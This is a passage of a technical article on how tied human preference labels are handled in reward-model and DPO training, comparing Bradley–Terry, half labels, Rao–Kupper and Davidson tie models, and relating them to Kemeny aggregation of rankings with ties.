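# Tied preference labels in reward-model training and the theory of aggregating rankings with ties

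## Preference labels, reward models and rankings with ties

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use later stages of training to shape how it answers people. One of these later stages is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The usual reason for asking for comparisons, given in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

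An annotator may have no preference between two summaries that cover the same facts in different words, even after reading both carefully. Developers must either turn that judgement into training data or discard it. In a separate field, the theory of voting and ranking, researchers have studied a similar problem since 1959. They ask how to combine several people's rankings into one when some of the rankings contain ties.

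### From a comparison to a score

The second model in RLHF, the reward model, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the response's score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that computes the score from the model's internal state at the end of the response. The training data records only which response won each comparison, not what score each response should get, so training needs a formula that links scores to choices.

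The standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that A wins depends only on the reward margin, $m = r_A - r_B$, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. A margin of 0 gives each response a 50% chance, a margin of 1 gives A about 73%, and a margin of 3 gives A about 95%. The chances of A winning and B winning add up to 100%, so the probability of a tie is zero.

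Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Write the label $q$ as 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. The cross-entropy loss of the pair is

$$L(m) = -q\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\,\log\sigma(-m),$$

with natural logarithms, and training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, so the margin is 1 and A's predicted chance of winning is 0.731. If the annotator chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$. If the annotator chose B, it is $-\log 0.269 = 1.313$. The slope of the loss, $\sigma(m) - q$, gives the strength of the correction. The first label pushes the margin up with strength 0.269 and the second pushes it down with strength 0.731, so a surprising label moves the scores more.

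For a single pair with a recorded winner, this loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the margin grows. The rest of the data and limits on training keep the scores from moving apart indefinitely. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting. The lack of a minimum matters little when the recorded winner really was better, but it matters more when a coin flip decided the winner.

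Direct preference optimization, or DPO, gets rid of the separate reward model. RLHF normally looks for a language model that earns high reward without drifting far from a frozen starting copy, the reference model, and a constant $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. That problem has an exact solution for any reward function, and one can run the solution backwards: given a language model, work out the reward for which it would be the best answer. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response comes out as $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes that response than the reference model does. The prompt term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves

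$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities under the trained and the reference model. DPO puts this margin into the same loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training has raised the log-probability of A by 6 and lowered that of B by 4, the margin is again 1 and a label for A again costs 0.313. The difficulty with ties comes along too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that DPO in its original form needs a clear winner and a clear loser in every pair.

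### Four treatments of a tied pair

An annotator may think that A and B, the same pair with the margin at 1, are equally good. Whether the annotator can record that depends on the interface. Lambert shows a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint.

The simplest way to handle a tie is to drop the pair from training. The pair then adds nothing to the loss, so only the other pairs determine whether its margin is 1 or 4. Chen and colleagues describe dropping ties as common practice and mention Llama 3 as an example. The drawback is that tied pairs can end up looking like decisive preferences. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that plain Bradley–Terry training of a reward model for generated video often gives them sizeable margins.

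Dropping a pair makes more sense when the labeller cannot compare the two items than when they judge them equal. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) distinguished these judgements in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers excluded only the pairs that contractors said they could not compare.

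A forced choice makes an indifferent annotator pick one response. The loss is then either 0.313 or 1.313, depending on the pick, and the training data don't record the indifference. If the annotator is equally likely to pick either response, the errors cancel over many similar pairs, but people under mild pressure to choose may not pick so evenly. Suppose that annotators who see no difference in quality pick the longer response seven times in ten. The average label is then 0.7, and the margin that fits it best is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85 in favour of the longer response. Length has become a spurious feature, correlated with preference in the training data without making the response better. This example is plausible, since Lambert lists a preference for verbosity among the known biases of preference data.

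The half label sets $q$ to 0.5, as Christiano and colleagues did for their "equally good" clips. The loss becomes the average of the losses for a win by either response, which is 0.813 at a margin of 1. Unlike those two losses, it has a minimum, at a margin of 0. Its slope is $\sigma(m) - \tfrac12$, which equals $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) derive the DPO version of this formula and conclude that a tie contributes nothing to the gradient if the model already gives it a margin of 0. The correction grows in proportion to the margin when the margin is small and levels off when it is large. In their training runs, they pick the winner of each tie at random, which gives the half label on average.

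With unlimited data, labelling a tie as 0.5 has the same effect as picking the winner by coin toss. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that two labelling scales lead to the same expected loss whenever the average label on each scale equals the share of the population that prefers the first response. With limited data, the 0.5 label is better because it removes the noise of the coin toss. The paper also shows that finer labels of this kind reduce a standard measure of how readily a class of models can fit random noise. Finer labels don't correct for an annotator who habitually picks the longer response, because that annotator's labels are biased, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

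The fourth treatment changes the probability model so that a tie has its own probability, which is highest at a margin of 0 and shrinks as the scores move apart. The loss of a tied pair is minus the logarithm of that probability. The classical versions are the Rao–Kupper model of 1967 and the Davidson model of 1970. If the Rao–Kupper model is set so that equally scored responses tie half the time, a margin of 1 gives a tie probability of 0.415, a loss of 0.879 and a correction of 0.366 towards zero.

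| Treatment | Loss at a margin of 1 | Push on the margin | Margin with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the pair | none | none | any |
| Forced choice, annotator picks A | 0.313 | 0.269 upwards | none, keeps growing |
| Forced choice, annotator picks B | 1.313 | 0.731 downwards | none, keeps falling |
| Half label | 0.813 | 0.231 downwards | 0 |
| Third outcome (Rao–Kupper) | 0.879 | 0.366 downwards | 0 |

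For a single tied pair, the half label and the third outcome both push the margin toward zero, but with different strength. Adding a third outcome also changes what the reward model learns from pairs that aren't tied, because giving some probability to ties leaves less for wins. At a margin of 1, the Rao–Kupper model gives A a 47.5% chance of winning outright, compared with 73.1% under Bradley–Terry. The loss on a label for A is therefore 0.744 instead of 0.313, and the label pushes the margin up about twice as hard.

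*Reward Lightning* reports that a third-outcome loss gathers the margins of tied pairs near zero while leaving large margins on decisive ones. The arithmetic predicts this result, but the loss with a half label is also lowest at a margin of zero. Comparing a third-outcome model with one trained on clear wins alone therefore cannot show whether the effect comes from the third outcome or from having ties in the training data. Researchers have also had little data to test on, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) lists the lack of human-annotated datasets with ties as a limitation of its experiments.

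### Rankings with ties

People can record their preferences by comparing pairs of responses or by ranking all of them. A ranking with ties is an ordered list of groups, where each item ranks above everything in later groups and ties with the other items in its own group. Mathematicians call the groups buckets and the ranking a bucket order or weak order. For example, "A | B, C" means that A comes first and that B and C tie for second. Three responses can be ranked in 6 ways without ties and 13 ways if ties are allowed. For four responses, there are 24 and 75 ways.

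In a ranking with ties, if A is tied with B and B with C, then A must be tied with C. Labels collected one pair at a time can break this rule. An annotator may find no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet still prefer A to C, because two differences too small to notice can add up to one large enough to notice.

To aggregate rankings is to find one ranking that best represents a set of them. Aledo, Gámez and Rosete (2025), in *A consensus set for the aggregation of partial rankings*, put it as a search for the order that lies closest to the stated preferences under some chosen measure of distance. Suppose three judges rank three responses:

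- the first judge gives A | B, C;
- the second gives A, B | C;
- the third gives B | A | C.

All three judges rank A above C. Two rank B above C, and the third ties them. One judge ranks A above B, one ranks B above A, and one ties them. The obvious summary is "A, B | C", and Kemeny's rule, which minimises a count of pairwise disagreements with the judges, gives the same ranking.

Other sets of rankings have no obvious summary. If the three judges answer A | B | C, B | C | A and C | A | B, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ranking can agree with all three majorities. A reward model trained on these judges' pairwise choices can't agree with all three either, because its scores are numbers and so always give a ranking. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the nine choices gives all three responses the same score, although no judge called any two of them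 tied.

A reward model is a kind of aggregation rule, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. It is trained on many people's judgements and produces a single ordering, and the loss function determines how it resolves their disagreements.

### Ten people who agree and ten who do not

Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and all ten answer "equal". In another group of ten, five are certain they prefer A and five are certain they prefer B.

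If a vote for A is coded as 1, a vote for B as 0 and "equal" as 0.5, ten ties and ten evenly split firm choices both average 0.5. The Bradley–Terry loss computed from that average is the same for both groups at every margin, with its minimum at zero, and more votes in the same proportions would not separate them. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, when labels record the share of annotators on each side, a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A model that treats ties as a third outcome does distinguish the groups, because ten ties raise its estimate of how often ties occur and ten firm choices lower it. But the margin between A and B is still zero for both groups, so the scores used to train the language model don't reflect the difference.

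Three terms distinguish these cases. An annotator tie is one annotator's label marking two responses as equally good. A voter tie occurs when one voter ranks two options equally on a ballot. A split vote occurs when opposing strict preferences in a group balance out, even if no member is indifferent. The first ten people produced ties, and the second ten produced a split vote.

Annotators and voters can give the same answer and mean different things by it. A voter reports her own preference, and *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (Romano, Coraggio and colleagues, 2026) describes a tie in Kemeny's framework as genuine indifference. An annotator usually follows written instructions and judges quality, perhaps on behalf of users unlike herself. Liu and colleagues go further and read each label as an estimate of the share of the population that prefers the first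 response, which makes an annotator's "equal" a forecast of a split vote. This assumption makes the half label mathematically convenient, but it also removes, by definition, the difference between the two groups of ten.

The difference affects the model's users. Either response suits everyone in the first group, but in the second, half the users get the response they liked less, whichever one the model learns to give. Aledo and colleagues give an example in which 60% of a group rank chicken and fish above fruit and nuts, and 40% rank them below. An established aggregation rule, which finds the bucket order closest to the average pairwise shares, ranks all four foods as tied. Aledo and colleagues object that this wrongly describes the group as having no preferences, and they propose reporting two rankings, weighted 0.6 and 0.4.

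Aggregation rules also differ on when a divided group counts as tied. Romano and colleagues give the example of 100 judges, 51 of whom prefer *a* to *b* and 49 *b* to *a*. The rule that tied the four foods also ties these two options, while Kemeny's rule ranks *a* first.

A target of 0.5 in a training set may therefore mean that one annotator judged the pair a tie, that many people were indifferent, or that they disagreed. Ranking theory has rules with known properties for combining such judgements, but they were developed for judges who all rank the same list of options. Preference data mostly consist of separate pairs, often with few annotators on each. When some of the labels are ties, what, if anything, can the theory add to reward-model training that a target of 0.5 does not already provide?

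## Probability models that give ties their own outcome

Statisticians devised the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models decades before anyone trained a reward model. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, notes that the original papers all used the same example, an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. Researchers now apply both models to work on language models. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes them among its methods for ranking LLMs. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) fits the Rao–Kupper model to the results, including ties, of a tournament of machine-written arguments. It then uses the fitted scores, minus a length penalty, as rewards in reinforcement learning.

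Both models keep the scores and the reward margin $m$, but they rest on different accounts of why ties happen.

### Rao and Kupper: a threshold of perception

The Bradley–Terry model can be interpreted as a model of noisy perception. A judge perceives the margin plus some random error, $m + \varepsilon$, and picks A if the sum is above zero. If the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution, the probability of picking A is exactly $\sigma(m)$.

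Rao and Kupper reasoned, as Chen and colleagues recount, that some judges' senses are not sharp enough to detect a small difference. They therefore added a threshold $\alpha$. The judge picks A if the perceived difference is above $\alpha$, picks B if it is below $-\alpha$, and calls a tie if it falls in between. With $\theta = e^{\alpha}$, this gives

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(m-\alpha) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}}, \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-m-\alpha) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}},$$

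$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2-1)\,P(\text{A wins})\,P(\text{B wins}).$$

The tie parameter $\theta$ is at least 1. Two responses with equal scores tie with probability $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$, so $\theta = 1$ gives the Bradley–Terry model and $\theta = 3$ makes equal responses tie half the time. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) build a variant of DPO on the same formulas but interpret the threshold $\alpha$ as uncertainty in the scores themselves, which comes from annotators who disagree and language models that judge inconsistently.

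### Davidson: keeping the odds between wins

Davidson started from a principle that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed in 1959, the choice axiom. Applied to a comparison of two items, it requires the odds of A winning against B winning to equal the ratio of their strengths:

$$\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_B}} = e^m.$$

Allowing ties may take probability away from both wins, but it has to take the same proportion from each. The axiom leaves open how likely a tie is. Davidson added the requirement that the tie probability be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, $P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu\sqrt{P(\text{A wins})\,P(\text{B wins})}$. Since the three probabilities add up to one,

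$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-m/2}\,P(\text{A wins}),$$

and B's probability of winning is $e^{-m}$ times A's. Equal responses tie with probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$, which is one half at $\nu = 1$. (Many works, *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* among them, write $\nu$ for what is $2\nu$ here, so a published parameter of 2 may mean the same as 1.)

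The two models already differ noticeably at a margin of 1, even with both set so that equal responses tie half the time.

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Odds of A's win to B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 | 2.72 |
| Rao–Kupper, $\theta = 3$ | 0.475 | 0.415 | 0.109 | 4.35 |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.143 | 2.72 |

The last column matters when ties are dropped from training. Under Davidson's model, the pairs with a clear winner follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes this as a gate, in which one step determines whether the pair ties and a second, ordinary Bradley–Terry step determines which response wins if it doesn't. Dropping ties therefore discards data but leaves the learned margins correct. The Rao–Kupper model has no such gate.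 A strong response can clear the threshold far more often than a weak one, so a Bradley–Terry model trained only on clear wins would overestimate the difference, learning a margin of $\log 4.35$, or 1.47, when the true margin is 1.

It is hard to tell from data which model is right. The two models measure margins on different scales, so comparing them at the same margin exaggerates how much their tie rates differ. At a margin of 4, Davidson's model gives 21% ties and Rao–Kupper gives 5%. But take a pair for which A's wins plus half the ties come to 88% of comparisons. Davidson's model puts that pair at a margin of 4 with 21% ties, and Rao–Kupper puts it at about 2.4 with 18% ties. Telling 21% from 18% takes a lot of labels. Agresti fitted a generalisation of each model to the full ribbon data, which used a seven-point scale from strong preference for one brand to strong preference for the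 other. Both fitted about equally well, with a misfit of 48.2 for Davidson's type and 49.8 for Rao and Kupper's, where about 53 would be normal for a correct model.

### How wins and ties move the margin

As before, the loss of a label is minus the logarithm of its probability. For Rao–Kupper, the losses are

$$L_{\text{A wins}} = -\log\sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = -\log\sigma(m-\alpha)-\log\sigma(-m-\alpha)-\log(\theta^2-1).$$

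The Rao–Kupper win loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with the margin reduced by $\alpha$. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of losses that subtract a required lead from the margin, and the Rao–Kupper win loss is the member that requires the same lead for every pair. So on data without ties, Rao–Kupper training with a fixed $\theta$ is just Bradley–Terry training with a constant offset.

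For Davidson, the losses are

$$L_{\text{A wins}} = \log\left(1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}\right), \qquad L_{\text{tie}} = L_{\text{A wins}}+\frac{m}{2}-\log 2\nu.$$

The slopes of these losses give the push that each label exerts on a margin of 1.

| Label | Bradley–Terry with half labels | Rao–Kupper, $\theta = 3$ | Davidson, $\nu = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 0.269 up | 0.525 up | 0.378 up |
| Tie | 0.231 down | 0.366 down | 0.122 down |
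| B wins | 0.731 down | 0.891 down | 0.622 down |

In Davidson's model, as in the other two, a win for A always pushes the margin up and a tie pulls it towards zero. Guo and colleagues contrast this with plain DPO on a tied pair that the dataset records as a win. At a margin of zero, the loss for a tie would leave the model unchanged, but DPO pushes the two responses apart with strength 0.5.

Chen and colleagues observe that a tie pushes the scores harder under Rao–Kupper than under Davidson. This follows from the formulas for the tie probability. Rao–Kupper's is a constant times $P(\text{A wins})\,P(\text{B wins})$, so the loss for a tie equals the loss for a win by A plus the loss for a win by B, up to an additive constant. One tie therefore has the same effect on the scores as two wins, one for each response. In the table, pushes of 0.891 down and 0.525 up combine to give 0.366 down. Davidson's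 tie probability is a constant times the square root of the same product, so a tie counts as half a win for each response. The push of 0.122 down under Davidson is the average of 0.622 down and 0.378 up.

Both identities hold at every margin and for every fixed value of the tie parameter, so they limit how a separate tie outcome can affect the scores. Under Davidson's model with $\nu$ fixed, ten ties pull the margin towards zero as hard as a five-to-five split vote does. Under Rao–Kupper, ten ties pull as hard as twenty firm choices that split evenly, which is twice as hard as the five-to-five vote.

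### The half label is a Davidson model in disguise

At $\nu = 1$ the similarity becomes an equivalence. The denominator of Davidson's formula is then a perfect square, $1+e^{-m}+2e^{-m/2} = (1+e^{-m/2})^2$, and the probabilities become

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(m/2)^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-m/2)^2.$$

Take minus the logarithm of each and compare it with the Bradley–Terry loss $L$ and its label $q$ from the previous section:

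- a win for A costs $-2\log\sigma(m/2)$, which is $2L(m/2)$ with $q = 1$;
- a tie costs $-\log\sigma(m/2)-\log\sigma(-m/2)-\log 2$, which is $2L(m/2)-\log 2$ with $q = 0.5$;
- a win for B costs $-2\log\sigma(-m/2)$, which is $2L(m/2)$ with $q = 0$.

For example, when the margin is 1, the half-label loss at half that margin is 0.724. Doubling this and subtracting $\log 2$ gives 0.755, which is minus the logarithm of the tie probability 0.470 in the table above. The $\log 2$ term depends on the number of ties in the data, not on the scores, so it does not affect training. Doubling the scores that minimise the half-label loss therefore gives scores that minimise the Davidson loss.

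Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, proved the equivalent result for chess, that the Elo update rule is a standard way of fitting the squared probabilities above. Elo gives each player half a point for a draw, but its usual description doesn't include the probability of a draw. The same probabilities arise if a judge compares A and B twice, each time by the Bradley–Terry rule at half the margin, then names a winner if the two verdicts agree and calls a tie if they don't. Both verdicts favour A with probability $\sigma(m/2)^2$, and they split with probability $2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$.

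A developer who trains with half labels is therefore already using a tie model implicitly. If the trained reward model gives a pair a margin of 1, the implied probabilities are 53% that A wins, 39% that they tie and 7% that B wins. In DPO, where the constant $\beta$ multiplies the whole margin, halving the margin is the same as halving $\beta$. Davidson's version of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ thus has the same solution as half-label DPO at $\beta = 0.05$. An experiment that runs both at the same $\beta$ compares two strengths of regularisation, so any difference in the results need not come from the treatment of ties.

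The third outcome can add something only if the tie parameter $\nu$ differs from 1. For any fixed $\nu$, the slope of the Davidson loss with respect to the margin $m$ is the expected label minus the actual label, where the expected label is $P(\text{A wins})+\tfrac12 P(\text{tie})$. Bradley–Terry training has the same form, with $\sigma(m)$ as the expected label, so $\nu$ changes only how margins map to expected labels.

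If the training procedure estimates $\nu$ from the data, the number of ties also affects the size of the margins. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (Edwards, 2025) gives an example with two players. In one match, the first player wins 48 games, loses 24 and draws none. In another, he wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32. Counting draws as half points makes the score 48 to 24 in both matches, so Bradley–Terry with half labels gives a strength ratio of 2 for each. Davidson's model gives 2 for the first match and 4 for the second, because for a single pair its estimate depends only on the ratio of wins. The statistician H. A. David had objected that draws between two players leave their estimated ratio unchanged, even though many draws suggest that the players are close. In the second match, the estimated tie parameter equals 1 in the notation used here, and the margins show the equivalence, since Davidson's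 margin of $2\log 2$ is twice the Bradley–Terry margin of $\log 2$.

Edwards concludes that the number of draws should not influence the strengths in this way. He recommends estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating how prone the players are to draw. He notes that this agrees with the simpler practice of counting a draw as half a win. He also shows that when every pair meets equally often, Davidson's model ranks players by wins plus half the draws, so it can give different distances between the scores than half points would, but the same order. This result does not carry over exactly to reward models, because preference data are far from a balanced tournament and a reward model computes its scores from text instead of storing one for each response. Still, it suggests looking for the benefit of a third outcome somewhere other than the ranking.

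A model with a tie parameter could plausibly improve on the half label when the tie rate varies across prompts. Some prompts have a single correct answer that most responses contain, and ties on them may be common for reasons largely unrelated to the general scale of the scores. A model with a separate $\nu$ for each type of prompt could represent this, unlike a fixed half label. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* treats separate Davidson models, each with its own tie parameter, as the natural classical baseline for comparing texts on several features. Chen and colleagues don't estimate the parameters in their training runs. They assume that equally good responses tie half the time and set $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$. In the Davidson model, $\nu = 1$ is exactly the value at which the model adds only a change of scale to the half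 label.

### Forced ties and shrunken margins

Many datasets contain no ties because the annotators had no way to record them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* works out what Bradley–Terry training learns from such data if the Rao–Kupper model describes people's real preferences. It also assumes that an annotator who sees a tie but has to choose picks each response with equal probability.

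Under a forced choice, A then wins with probability $P(\text{A wins})+\tfrac12 P(\text{tie})$. With unlimited data, Bradley–Terry training finds the margin $\hat m$ for which $\sigma(\hat m)$ equals that probability. Solving for $\hat m$ gives the paper's bias theorem:

$$\hat m = m + \log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-m}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-m}}.$$

The second term always has the opposite sign to $m$, so training shrinks every margin except zero. For $\theta = 3$ and a true margin of 1, A wins outright in 47.5% of comparisons and gets half of the 41.5% that are ties, for a total of 68.3%. The learned margin is therefore $\log(0.683/0.317) = 0.77$. A margin shrinks by at most $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$, which is 0.51 for $\theta = 3$.

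How much this matters depends heavily on $\theta$. From the ribbon data, which come from human judges, Agresti estimated a "no preference" threshold of 0.37, or $\theta = 1.45$.

| $\theta$ | Equal items tie | Learned margin when the true one is 1 | Largest possible shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 | 18% | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.36 | 1.62 |

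At the secretaries' tie rate, the bias would hardly be worth correcting. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* uses $\theta = 5$ in its language-model experiments because that value gave the best test accuracy, not because it matched a measured tie rate. The paper argues that near-ties are common, and cites as evidence that reward models trained on a well-known dataset give many pairs margins close to zero. But a Bradley–Terry model also gives a small margin to a pair that divides people sharply, so small margins alone don't establish a high tie rate.

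Shrinkage is also less harmful than it looks in the table. Multiplying every margin by 0.75 has the same effect as dividing $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, by 0.75, and developers tune $\beta$ anyway. Tuning can't undo uneven shrinkage, however. At $\theta = 3$, very small margins shrink by 25%, while a margin of 3 shrinks by 15%, to 2.54. Small differences in quality lose some weight relative to large ones, but no pair changes its order.

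The theorem is exact for a single pair of responses. With three responses scored 2, 1 and 0, it gives learned margins of 0.77 for each neighbouring pair and 1.61 for the outer pair. The two neighbouring margins should add up to the outer one, but they add up to 1.54, so no set of scores can produce all three. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry training would give margins of about 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58. The mismatch is small, but the formula is only an approximation for a reward model that scores many responses to the same prompt.

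The proposed correction relies on each learned margin corresponding to exactly one true margin. During training, it treats the reward model's current margin as the shrunken one, solves the equation above for the true margin, and uses that larger value in the Bradley–Terry loss.

As the paper states the steps, the correction appears to go in the wrong direction. Training stops when the value inside the loss matches the data, which for a true margin of 1 means a value of 0.77. The value inside the loss is the enlarged margin, so the reward model's own margin ends up at 0.58, which enlarges to 0.77. The procedure therefore shrinks the margin twice. One simple fix is to train normally and enlarge the margins afterwards, which turns 0.77 back into 1. Another is to put the shrunken version of the current margin into the loss, so that the value there reaches 0.77 only when the model's margin reaches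 1. The paper reports better test accuracy with its correction, but accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and the correction doesn't change that for any given pair. If the gain is real, it probably arises because enlarging the margins during training puts less weight on pairs the model already ranks correctly and more on pairs it ranks wrongly.

### Labels that are right on average

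Liu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about third-outcome models and defend the half label. Their theory assumes only that labels are unbiased in the sense defined in the previous section, meaning that the average label for a pair equals $p$, the share of the population that prefers the first response. Individual labels may be far off, like the guesses at an ox's weight in Francis Galton's 1907 report, whose average missed by one pound.

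Suppose $p = 0.8$. On a two-option scale, an unbiased label must be 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. On a scale with ties, it can also be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. Liu and colleagues prove that every unbiased scheme is a mixture of two-value schemes of this kind.

These schemes share the same average loss, so they differ only in how much noise they add to training when data are limited. At $p = 0.8$, the two-option label has variance 0.16 and the label from the scheme with ties has variance 0.06. If the judge compares twice and calls a tie when the verdicts split, the label has variance 0.08, half that of the two-option label.

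Finer labels can lower Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit noise. It is computed by attaching a random plus or minus sign to each training pair, finding the model whose losses line up best with the signs, and averaging the result over many draws of the signs. A class with high complexity can overfit easily. If each label of 0.5 is replaced by a coin toss between 0 and 1, the average loss of any one model stays the same, but the search for the best-fitting model can fit chance patterns in the tosses, so the complexity rises or stays equal. Liu and colleagues prove this for any pair of scales in which the coarser label is the finer one plus noise that averages to zero. A scale with ties is therefore at least as good as a forced choice and at best as good as knowing $p$ itself.

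That result concerns an upper limit on the error and doesn't establish how much smaller the actual error will be. The two scales can also have equal complexity. The comparison is between datasets of the same size, but an annotator may need more or less time for a three-way choice.

Liu and colleagues object to the Rao–Kupper model for two reasons. They argue that a reward model has to guide later training and does not need to predict how often people tie. The model also adds a parameter to tune, and they expect this to become more difficult on five-point scales. The first objection is strong, and the equivalence with Davidson's model supports it. The second is weaker, because statisticians estimate such parameters from the data along with the scores. In Agresti's version, a five-point scale needs only two thresholds, and he estimated three from the ribbon data without difficulty.

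The two theories predict the same numbers but disagree about whether the learned margin needs correcting. If preferences follow Rao–Kupper and people break ties evenly, the average half label for a true margin of 1 is $0.475+\tfrac12\times 0.415$, or 0.683. That is also A's share under a forced choice, so the half label is unbiased in the sense of Liu and colleagues and leads to the same learned margin of 0.77. Replacing forced choices with half labels therefore reduces noise, but the margin still shrinks from 1 to 0.77. In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, the true reward is the quantity that judges perceive through a threshold, so 0.77 is an error. For Liu and colleagues, the target is the share of people who prefer A, and 0.77 is the right margin for a share of 68.3%. Preference labels cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what the scores should mean.

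Whether people break ties evenly is an empirical question, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Suppose again that annotators who see no difference pick the longer response seven times in ten, with $\theta$ still at 3. Two equally good responses should have a margin of 0, but a forced choice gives the longer one 60% of the votes and a margin of 0.41. A correction that enlarges margins would raise this false preference to 0.54. If A is better by 1, its learned margin is 1.19 when it is the longer response and 0.41 when it is the shorter one. An error of that size matters more than the shrinkage the theorem describes.

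Labels can also be biased when annotators are careful. An annotator who reports her own preference, and a tie only when she has none, provides a sample of the population's preferences. But Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, which asks each annotator to estimate $p$ instead. An annotator who correctly estimates that 65% prefer A, and can choose only 0, 0.5 or 1, will choose 0.5, the nearest option. If every annotator does this, the average label is 0.5 and the learned margin is 0, when the margin for a 65% share should be 0.62. The average would be correct only if some annotators rounded up to 1.

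A direct test would show the same pairs to two groups of annotators, one with a tie option and one without, and check whether wins plus half the ties in the first group match wins in the second. If they do not match, the equivalence that Liu and colleagues prove would not hold for these annotators, but the tie option could still give more accurate labels. In the example with the longer response, the forced choice gives an average label of 0.6, while annotators who can call a tie give 0.5, the correct value for two responses of equal quality.

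## Kemeny consensus for rankings with ties

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models treat each label as partly random and estimate the scores behind it. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed choosing, from all possible rankings, the one closest to several judges' complete rankings of the same items, without using scores or probabilities. Both the judges' rankings and the result may contain ties, so the distance measure needs a fixed value for how much "A and B are equal" disagrees with "A is better than B".

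### The distance between two rankings

The Kemeny distance compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. A pair adds 0 if both rankings order it the same way or both tie it, 1 if only one ties it, and 2 if they order it oppositely. The distance between A | B | C and "A, B | C" is therefore 1, and the distance between A | B | C and C | B | A is 6. The ranking that ties all three responses is at distance 3 from both A | B | C and C | B | A.

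As a formula, let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if ranking $X$ puts item $i$ ahead of item $j$, −1 if it puts $i$ behind $j$, and 0 if it ties them. Then

$$d(X,Y) = \tfrac12\sum_{i,j}|x_{ij}-y_{ij}|.$$

The sum covers each pair twice, once in each direction, so a reversed pair contributes $\tfrac12(2+2) = 2$ and a one-sided tie contributes $\tfrac12(1+1) = 1$. Some works halve these values. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield, 2018) counts a reversal as 1 and a one-sided tie as ½. The choice of unit doesn't change which ranking is closest.

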